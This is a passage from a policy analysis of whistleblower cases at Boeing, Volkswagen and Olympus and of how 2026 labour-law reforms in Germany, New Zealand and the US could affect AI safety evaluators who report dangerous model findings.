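The aviation whistleblower law of 2000, known as AIR21, covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors. It defined a contractor as a company that performed safety-sensitive work for an airline, so it was unclear when a manufacturer's staff could use the law. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, filed a complaint under AIR21 in 2017. The complaint was still before a Labor Department judge when he died in 2024. Many Boeing engineers in the Seattle area also had a union, but it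 did not represent managers such as Pierson.

In June 2018 Pierson emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended stopping production. He later testified to Congress that he told the manager the military would have stopped in such circumstances, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired early that August. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board, but the company kept the factory running.

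Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, filed an internal ethics complaint after the second crash. He alleged that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking sensor data, partly because of its cost. *The Seattle Times*, which obtained the complaint in 2019, reported that he also described a strong fear of retaliation.

No court appears to have found that Boeing retaliated against Pierson or Ewbank. There is better evidence of fear among the employees who approve parts of an aircraft's design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 company survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees knew about the ten-second response and did not tell the FAA.

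In December 2020 Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers. It also barred supervisors at companies that build large airliners from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA. If both rules had applied in 2012, someone who knew about the simulator result might have been more willing to report it. But AIR21 protects reports of suspected violations of aviation safety law, and an engineer with a bad feeling about a design might not have known of a violation.

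In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A better whistleblower law could not have done much at that point, because the regulator already knew of the danger and thought it had time.

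The 2020 changes have not removed the fear of retaliation either. The same Act set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising its certification staff. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. American regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015.

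Volkswagen engineers objected to the company's emissions-cheating software in autumn 2006, nine years before the cheating became public. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, the engineers had their supervisors' support and took the matter to a more senior manager. The manager decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

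These engineers had far more job security than Boisjoly or Shultz. German dismissal law protected them, and Volkswagen had a powerful works council and union, and employee representatives on its supervisory board. In 2006 the company also appointed outside lawyers to receive confidential reports. But Germany had no general whistleblower statute until 2023. An engineer who went to the authorities in 2006 would have had to hope that a labour court would put the public interest above loyalty to the employer. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide Brigitte Heinisch's case until 2011.

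The engineers kept working on it, and no employee appears to have told a regulator for almost nine years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen misled regulators about the cause until August 2015, when an employee told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. According to the statement of facts, the employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions by doing so.

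No public record shows that Volkswagen dismissed anyone for objecting to its emissions-cheating software in 2006, but several employees who went along with the scheme were later convicted. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in the United States in 2017, and a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in 2025. Daniel Donovan, an American employee, alleged that Volkswagen dismissed him in Michigan in December 2015 after he objected to the deletion of data. The company denied that his departure had anything to do with emissions.

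A whistleblower statute might well have changed the outcome, since cheating on an emissions test clearly broke the law. In 2006, it would have given the objectors a protected way to go to an authority after the senior manager overruled them. But many of those who knew had also taken part, and ordinary whistleblower protection does not excuse a person's own crimes.

In November 2015, Volkswagen told employees covered by collective agreements that it would not dismiss them or sue them for damages if they came forward about the emissions scandal by the end of the month, and about 50 did. The scandal was already public, so some may have wanted to talk before colleagues named them. Even so, the response suggests that employees had kept quiet because they feared punishment for their own part in the fraud. Dismissal law could not remove that fear, because fraud is a valid ground for dismissal.

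The engineers do not seem to have told the works council about the software. After the scandal broke, the council's chair, Bernd Osterloh, called for a climate in which staff could raise problems openly with their superiors. It is striking that he had to ask for this at a company where employees had so much formal power.

### Olympus

In 2007 Masaharu Hamada, a salesman at the Japanese camera and endoscope maker Olympus, learned that his superiors were trying to hire staff away from one of the company's business partners. He feared that this would damage the relationship and might expose the partner's trade secrets. His concern was about business ethics, and was far less serious than a danger to the public.

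Japanese law would have made it hard for Olympus to dismiss him, but employers had wide discretion to move staff between jobs. The Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force for a year, but it covered only breaches of listed laws and set no penalty for retaliation.

Hamada used Olympus's compliance hotline, and the compliance office revealed his identity to the managers he had complained about. Olympus then transferred him to a job outside his expertise. He said the company restricted his contact with people outside his new department, gave him poor appraisals and made him study material meant for new recruits.

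Hamada sued Olympus in 2008 and lost in the Tokyo District Court. In August 2011 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the transfer was retaliatory and an abuse of the employer's power, and awarded him ¥2.2 million, then about $28,000. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand in June 2012, five years after his report. Hamada sued again, saying that Olympus still did not give him suitable work, and the company settled in 2016 for ¥11 million, a little under $100,000.

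A tougher law on dismissal would not have helped this employee, because his employer transferred him and never tried to dismiss him. He needed a hotline that kept his name secret and a quick way to reverse the transfer. Even the criminal penalties that Japan's parliament approved in June 2025 apply to dismissal and formal discipline, not to ordinary transfers. A German works council's right to withhold consent to transfers would have come closer to protecting him.

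Six weeks after Hamada's victory in the High Court, the Olympus board dismissed the chief executive, Michael Woodford, who had been asking about suspicious payments. He went to the press, and the company soon admitted that executives had been hiding investment losses since the 1990s. An anonymous insider had already given documents about the payments to the magazine *Facta*. Newspapers had reported Hamada's treatment by the time of that leak. His treatment would have given any colleague a good reason to avoid the hotline, though nobody has shown that it influenced the insider.

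Woodford brought a claim in London, and Olympus settled it for £10 million. Comparing this with the salesman's case shows how small the financial deterrent was when Olympus retaliated against an ordinary employee. It reveals little about the two legal systems, because a chief executive's contract is worth far more than a salesman's.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Job security | Whistleblower statute | Gag terms | Collective body | Outcome |
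|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | At-will | None that clearly applied | Order not to speak publicly after the accident | No known role | Managers overruled the engineers, and the company sidelined two of them |
| Theranos | At-will | California's general statute | Confidentiality agreements, backed by legal threats | No known role | Both employees resigned, and regulators later shut the laboratory |
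| Boeing | At-will for managers, union contracts for many engineers | AIR21, with uncertain coverage of manufacturers | No known role | Unions, but not for managers | Warnings did not prevent either crash |
| Volkswagen | Strong | None | Ordinary duty of confidentiality | Works council, union and half the supervisory board | Staff objected internally, but the cheating went on for nine years |
| Olympus | Strong against dismissal, weak against transfer | Yes, without penalties | Restrictions on outside contact after his report | No known role | Hamada kept his job and won in court, but lost his career |

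Job security does not seem to determine whether people object. Thiokol's engineers argued for hours despite having almost none, while Volkswagen's engineers, who had a great deal, gave up after one senior manager overruled them. Job security may matter more for how long someone can sustain a dispute. Olympus paid Hamada a salary throughout his eight years of litigation against it, and few American employees could expect the same.

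Whistleblower statutes gave little protection to the people in these cases. No statute clearly applied where two of the employers operated, and Hamada won because the High Court considered his transfer an abuse of power. Congress closed gaps in coverage for the staff of contractors and aircraft manufacturers only after the accidents. Employees of an AI company are in a similar position if they see a danger that legislators have not yet thought of.

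Confidentiality terms had their clearest effect at Theranos, where the company's lawyers used them to threaten people. At Volkswagen, secrecy lasted much longer without any special confidentiality agreement, because many of those who knew shared the blame.

The evidence on collective bodies is thin. Volkswagen's works council was exceptionally powerful and did not expose the fraud, but it may not have known about it. Thiokol's engineers had no such body, and McDonald recovered his position because members of Congress could threaten the company's contracts. Most AI developers depend less on a single government customer than Thiokol did, so their employees could not count on the same pressure from Congress.

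The outcome of each warning depended heavily on who received it. Cheung wrote to a regulator that had inspectors and the power to close a laboratory. The Thiokol engineers' objections stopped two levels below the people who could have cancelled the launch. In the Boeing case, the regulator had its own estimate of the danger and still allowed the aircraft to fly. California's attorney general, who can receive reports under SB 53, has much less power over an AI model than Cheung's regulator had over a laboratory.

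These five cases cannot establish that a particular law caused a particular outcome. Germany, Japan and the United States differ in their regulators, courts and working culture as well as their labour law, and five cases are far too few to separate those influences. The engineers' situations also differed, since Volkswagen's were being asked to help commit an offence, while Thiokol's were disputing a judgement about risk.

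The cases are also famous because something went badly wrong. Boisjoly wrote that research had found that organisations punish every whistleblower who goes outside. Looking at well-known cases would tend to lead to that conclusion, because they leave out employees whose warnings led to a quiet repair. A fairer test would compare these companies with others where staff raised an equally serious danger and managers dealt with it, but hardly anyone keeps a public record of launches that were called off.

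## Looser labour law as a way to speed up AI

Volkswagen's engineers had strong job security and still stopped objecting after one manager overruled them. If job security does so little to encourage dissent, a government might reasonably reduce it to speed up technological progress. Germany's government wants to loosen dismissal rules for its best-paid employees, and New Zealand has already done so. In the United States, Congress may override state AI laws, which could remove whistleblower protection without changing the rules on dismissal.

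### Why expensive dismissals might slow technology

Most risky projects fail, and a company that closes one may want to dismiss the people who worked on it. The more expensive dismissal is, the more the company loses when a project fails, so a cautious company may never start the project, or may start it in another country.

In *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), Olivier Coste, a former EU official who became a technology entrepreneur, and the economist Yann Coatanlem estimated what large companies spend when they restructure. They put the cost for each employee who leaves at about 7 months' pay in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France.

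On those figures, closing a team of 100 researchers who each earn €220,000 would cost about €13 million in the United States and €57 million in Germany. Suppose a company runs five such teams for two years and four of them fail. The payroll comes to €220 million in either country. Closing the four failed teams adds about €51 million in the United States and €227 million in Germany, where it roughly doubles the total cost.

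The estimates are for large restructurings, where a company often has to negotiate with unions and works councils, so a small Munich office would probably pay much less. Frontier AI developers also spend more on computing power than on salaries, so dismissal costs make up a smaller share of their losses from a failed project than they would at a software company.

### What the studies found

Some research supports the argument. *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind, 2016) found that risky, innovative industries are relatively smaller in countries with strict dismissal rules. *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms, and Innovation* (Griffith and Macartney, 2014) found that multinational companies produced more patents in countries with strict rules, but did more of their technologically advanced work where the rules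 were loose. Frontier AI is clearly technologically advanced work.

Evidence from the United States, however, suggests that protecting workers from dismissal can increase innovation. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) compared states whose courts adopted exceptions to at-will employment at different times, and found that innovation and the creation of new companies rose after adoption. The effect came mainly from the good-faith exception, which bars employers from dismissing someone in bad faith, for instance to avoid paying a bonus they have earned. They suggest that employees put more effort into a risky idea if the company can't push them out once the idea succeeds.

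But in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found fewer new firms and lower productivity after states adopted the same kind of laws. The two papers' findings on new companies conflict, so neither should carry much weight alone.

The US and European results may conflict less than they appear to. An American exception for bad faith only lets an employee sue over an unfair motive, so it does not make closing a failed project expensive. German law also requires a justification for each dismissal and often leads to a negotiated payment, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. If the cost of closing projects is what discourages risky technology, a government could reduce that cost and still forbid companies to dismiss critics.

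### Germany's plan for high earners

Germany's governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats announced 34 measures on 2 July 2026. The sixth measure in the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) would make it easier to end a high earner's job in return for severance, starting on 1 January 2027. It would apply to annual incomes above 1.75 times the income ceiling for pension contributions. Hartmann calculates in *Separating from High Earners* that this threshold is €177,450 for 2026, and expects the measure to cover well below one per cent of employees. At an AI developer, it could cover many of the researchers.

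The coalition copied the idea from banking. Since 2019, large banks have been able to ask a court, without giving a reason, to end the employment of certain staff whose decisions create financial risk. Any employer can already do this with senior executives. The new rule would depend only on an employee's pay, whatever their role.

A company still could not simply pay someone to leave. Simmons & Simmons' *High Earners and Unfair Dismissal* (2026) explains that the company would first have to give notice and defend the dismissal in court. If it lost, it could have the court end the job anyway and set the severance, which lawyers call dissolution against severance.

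The cabinet approved a bill with a threshold of about €180,000 on 18 November, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs* (2026). *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026) reports that the bill gives employees a 12-month transition period after the law takes effect, and that the new rule therefore could not apply before 2028. The Bundestag does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

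The kinds of pay that count towards the threshold matter a great deal for AI staff. Ogletree, a law firm, expected the government to count fixed pay, as the banking rule does. According to *Kündigungsschutz für Gutverdiener* (Schebitz, 2026), the labour ministry's draft referred to a fixed, agreed annual salary. Under that definition, a researcher with a salary of €170,000 and shares worth €300,000 a year would keep full protection, while one with €190,000 in cash and no shares would lose part of it. A pay rise could also push someone over the threshold, and Hartmann advises employers to identify staff who might cross it.

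The rule may face a constitutional challenge. Hartmann expects challengers to ask the courts whether income alone is a fair reason to treat employees differently, and whether the change upsets legitimate expectations. The transition period probably helps the government on the second question but doesn't address the first.

### Four years on fixed-term contracts

Another part of the bill could affect junior researchers below the threshold more. For people hired by the end of 2030, it would raise the limit on fixed-term contracts without a specific reason from two years and three extensions to four years and six extensions. A researcher could then have up to seven contracts in a row, with a decision about their future every seven months on average.

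After three years, an evaluator who today would have a permanent job or have left the company could still be on a fixed-term contract, waiting for the next extension. Companies in Germany that are less than four years old can already use these contracts for up to four years, so the change would matter most at established employers.

### Who supports the plan, and whether it is about AI

Business groups had wanted the severance option to cover more employees. In May, the Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft (INSM), an employer-funded lobby group, registered a demand for such an option and suggested starting it at the pension ceiling of €101,400 (INSM, *Abfindungsoption im Kündigungschutz*, 2026). The Christian Democrats' Economic Council also wanted the option for incomes above the ceiling, according to *Wirtschaftsrat fordert Abfindungsoption für Spitzenverdiener* (2026). Setting the threshold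 at 1.75 times the ceiling leaves out many engineers whom both groups wanted to include.

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the trade unions' research foundation, argues in *Pläne zur Schwächung des Kündigungsschutzes* (2026) that neither the data nor the law supports weakening dismissal protection. The German executives' association ULA, which represents people the change would affect, also complained in *Koalitionsausschuss lässt Fach- und Führungskräfte im Stich* that the coalition was abandoning specialists and managers.

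The draft bill's stated aim is to make it easier for companies to hire, according to Knauth (2026), in *Bundesregierung*. Labour minister Alexander Schweitzer spoke of keeping jobs in Germany, enabling new hiring and preparing for "future-oriented jobs". In the July programme, the promised support for AI is in a separate measure that also covers cars, chemicals and batteries. Parliament could therefore pass a rule that happens to suit AI developers without discussing how it affects their safety staff.

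The innovation argument is also a weak case for the reform. A company that closes a failed project can already dismiss staff on operational grounds. The new rule helps only after the company has failed to justify the dismissal. Sometimes that failure will be technical, such as choosing the wrong person from a team that really had to shrink. But the rule will also cover a company that dismissed one employee and could not show a good reason.

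### Works councils, shelf companies and company officers

One of the coalition's labour measures explicitly aims to let companies introduce software, updates and AI tools faster. The coalition says this must respect works councils' rights. It asked unions and employers to suggest by mid-October how the law could make introducing them easier.

CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* judges the package from the employers' side. It found no concrete proposal to change section 87, which gives works councils a say over monitoring technology. CMS considers the German rule a serious disadvantage for international companies because they can introduce the same system elsewhere without comparable delay. It warns that leaving the matter to unions and employers could postpone binding rules for years.

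If parliament weakened section 87, councils could lose their say over software that scans staff messages for leaks. A general exception for AI tools could have this effect, because a company could use an AI model to do the scanning. A narrow exception for routine updates would not affect the councils' power over such software.

The coalition would strengthen board-level codetermination. A European company (SE) fixes its rules on employee board seats when it is founded. Some founders set up a "shelf SE" with no staff, and therefore no employee seats, and start using it later. CMS explains that this can leave the company without codetermination even after it has grown. The coalition wants to end the practice, and the cabinet's bill would strengthen codetermination rules for SEs, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Arbeitsrechtsreform*.

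Another measure would stop requiring German companies to appoint certain officers, such as those responsible for waste or emissions, where EU law does not require them. The government says it will keep the level of protection and punish breaches heavily. CMS points out that these officers generally have special protection against dismissal. Germany has no such post for AI safety, but the model would suit an evaluator well because it gives a named person a legal duty to check and makes it hard for the company to remove them. Creating such a post would now conflict with the government's policy of having fewer officers.

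### The evaluator in Munich at €220,000

Suppose the evaluator in Munich earns a fixed salary of €220,000 a year, or about €18,300 a month, and has worked for three years in an office large enough for dismissal protection to apply. The company dismisses them after the explosives finding, saying they mishandled confidential files. Ten months after the notice period ends, a labour court accepts that the evaluator broke a rule but decides that a warning would have been enough.

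| | Present law | Under the reform, if the company requests dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Continues, unless the company shows why the two sides can no longer work together usefully | Ends, with effect from the end of the notice period |
| Back pay for the ten months | About €183,000, less what the evaluator earned elsewhere | None |
| Severance | None, unless the court dissolves the job or the parties agree on a sum | Set by the court, up to €220,000 |
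| Work during an appeal | The evaluator can usually insist on it | No longer available |

The severance would probably be well below the maximum. Hartmann notes that courts consider length of service, age and job prospects, and an AI evaluator with three years' service has a short tenure and good prospects. The award would be €27,500 at half a month's pay per year of service, or €55,000 at a full month's pay. A court might award more if it thought the dismissal had no basis at all.

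The reform would also change settlement negotiations. Today an evaluator with a good case can hold out for a large settlement while back pay grows. After the reform, both sides would base their negotiations on the award a court was likely to make, so Hartmann expects demands to fall. Evaluators would also lose bonuses that depend on continued employment, and a company would probably argue that they should lose shares due to vest during the case.

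The money hardly changes for someone who quickly finds another job. If the evaluator had started equally paid work two months after the notice period, present law would give them about €37,000 in back pay, which is within the range of likely severance awards. But under the looser law they would lose any right to return to their old job, and with it the chance to see the next model's test results.

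### When retaliation is suspected but unproven

Dissolution is available only if the dismissal's sole defect is the lack of a good reason. The employee keeps the job if the company also failed to consult the works council properly or if the dismissal letter has no original signature. An American manager could easily make the second mistake by dismissing someone by email. Simmons & Simmons expect these limits to survive the reform. But a company can often correct such a mistake by starting the dismissal again, so these limits mainly give the employee time.

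Germany's whistleblower statute forbids retaliation, and a dismissal that breaks a statutory ban is void. If a court finds that a company dismissed an evaluator for making a protected report, it should therefore refuse to dissolve the employment contract, however highly paid the evaluator is.

The evaluator does not need to prove the company's motive to get that result. Suppose they had reported the finding to the company's reporting office as a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act and lost their job six weeks later. The court would presume retaliation, so if the evidence left the judges unsure, the company should lose on this point and the evaluator should keep their job.

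The presumption can still fail if the company proves that it had another motive, even one too weak to justify dismissal. In the example above, it might show that it had dismissed two other people who mishandled files in the same way but had not reported anything. The dismissal would then be unjustified but not retaliatory. Under present law the evaluator would normally keep the job, but under the reform the company could have the employment relationship dissolved.

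The whistleblower statute may also not cover the report if the evaluator spoke only to managers, raised a danger that involved no breach of the law, or sent the results to a nonprofit such as METR. Germany's Civil Code still forbids employers to punish staff for exercising their rights, but under that rule the employee generally has to prove the employer's motive. A judge who only suspected retaliation would therefore have to grant the dissolution.

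This would require judges to consider motive in cases where they can now ignore it. A court that finds no good reason for a dismissal can usually stop there, since the employee has won. If the company asked for dissolution, the court would have to decide whether the dismissal was also retaliation. Trials might take longer, and more of the evidence would concern managers' private opinions of the evaluator.

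No German court can have ruled yet on how the new rule interacts with the whistleblower presumption. Parliament could settle much of this question by barring dissolution whenever an employee made a protected report in the previous year and the company has not disproved retaliation. This would restrict employers very little, because most high earners never file such a report. An employee could file one just to gain protection, but would still need reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

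### New Zealand and EU Inc.

New Zealand has gone further than Germany plans to. Parliament changed the law in early 2026 so that employees paid NZ$200,000 or more a year (roughly €100,000) generally cannot claim that their dismissal was unjustified. Existing staff have a transition period, and an employer can agree in the contract to keep the old protection. Under Germany's plan, a company would still have to defend its reasons in court and pay if they were inadequate, which a New Zealand employer of a high earner can usually avoid.

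Employees can still bring other claims after the change, including for whistleblower retaliation. New Zealand's whistleblower statute covers serious risks to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law, so an evaluator with the explosives finding could probably use it. They would then be in much the same position as an employee in New York, who has a fairly broad whistleblower law but little other protection.

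Australia has also long excluded many high earners from unfair dismissal claims. But if one of them alleges that an employer acted against them because of a complaint they made about their work, the employer has to prove that it did not. A country can therefore give up general protection for well-paid staff and still make retaliation claims fairly easy to bring.

The European Commission's "EU Inc." proposal concerns company law. It would create a single type of company that founders could use throughout the EU. Supporters also call it the 28th regime because it would sit beside the 27 national ones. National law would still govern dismissal, and employees at a German office of an EU Inc. could still elect a works council.

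Employees' board seats are less secure. Germany's rules on board seats apply to companies formed under German law, so a developer that chose another legal form might never have to give its staff seats, however many people it employed in Germany. The German government has promised to insist that the new legal form not undermine codetermination. The danger is still distant for frontier AI, because the leading developers are American and employ few people in Germany.

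### Federal override of SB 53

Companies also argue that different AI rules in each US state slow them down. Congress has several times considered overriding those rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which would also override some state laws. Politico published the bill in October. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the override wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law, so the company may not have intended to remove the whistleblower chapter. But if Congress passed the bill, a court would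 apply its wording regardless of what Anthropic had intended.

A federal law aimed at state AI regulation could displace the whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53, because the chapter applies only to frontier developers. Such a law would be unlikely to displace Section 1102.5, which protects employees in every industry. A company could argue that the SB 53 chapter is an AI law despite its place in the Labor Code, while an employee would argue that it is an employment law. If Congress did not mention whistleblowers, courts would have to decide whether the federal law displaced the chapter.

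The table shows how two evaluators in San Francisco would fare under three versions of an override. One has found that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, but launching it breaks no law. The other has learned that the company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework.

| What Congress enacts | The pathogen finding | The skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides state safety duties but expressly keeps state whistleblower laws | Still protected under SB 53 | Protected under section 1102.5 only if a federal law imposes a similar duty |
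| It overrides all state law specific to frontier AI and adds no whistleblower section | No clear protection | The same |
| It does this and adds section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft | Probably protected as a danger to public health or safety | Protected if a federal law imposes a similar duty |

The last version could leave many employees better off than they are now. Section 113 would cover staff outside California, contractors, and dangers too small to count as catastrophic, including the explosives finding. But Californians might lose parts of SB 53 that the federal text did not replace, such as the anonymous internal channel and the right to ask for a temporary injunction.

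The middle version would be the worst for them, and it could happen by accident. Lawmakers may spend months negotiating over audits and incident reports and leave whistleblower protections for another bill, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act appear to have done. Employees can also lose protection without any change to the law, as SpaceX's engineers did when the labour board decided it had no jurisdiction over their employer. Congress could avoid the problem with one sentence preserving state laws against retaliation.

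### Whether job security matters much for AI researchers

Many AI researchers can find another job in weeks, so they may not need a court to protect their current one. A researcher in Germany with several offers might lose less by accepting a dismissal than by fighting it. Looser dismissal rules could even help safety if they persuaded developers to hire more evaluators in Munich, since hiring is less risky when a company can end the job later.

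But how easily a researcher can move depends on other laws. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements in Britain to bar some staff from working for rivals for up to a year, on full pay. German employers can impose a ban of up to two years if they pay at least half the former salary. A government that wanted both faster technological progress and freer dissent could start by limiting these agreements, because they also keep skilled people out of new companies.

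Leaving also does less for the public than for the researcher. A researcher who moves to a competitor still earns a good salary, but the company they warned about keeps its model and has one fewer critic. Employees on work visas, evaluators early in their careers and anyone with a reputation as a leaker cannot count on a quick job offer.

A whistleblower law may matter more than general job security. It can protect employees who report a concern even in an office of eight people, during a probationary period or above a salary threshold, and it need not make failed projects more expensive to close. Germany's bill leaves that protection in place but weakens general job security, which is the fallback for people whose reports the whistleblower law does not cover. Many warnings about AI are not covered because they concern dangers that are legal or harms that are only predicted.

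Governments have also strengthened whistleblower protection over the same period. California, the EU and Japan did so in 2026, and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027.

Britain will lift its cap on unfair dismissal compensation on the day Germany's coalition had first planned to loosen protection for high earners. Both countries have weak growth and want AI companies to invest. If the German bill passes unchanged, from 2028 an evaluator in London earning £300,000 who was unfairly dismissed could claim all the salary they lost. A colleague in Munich with the same fixed pay could also prove in court that their dismissal was unfair, but receive only a few months' severance.
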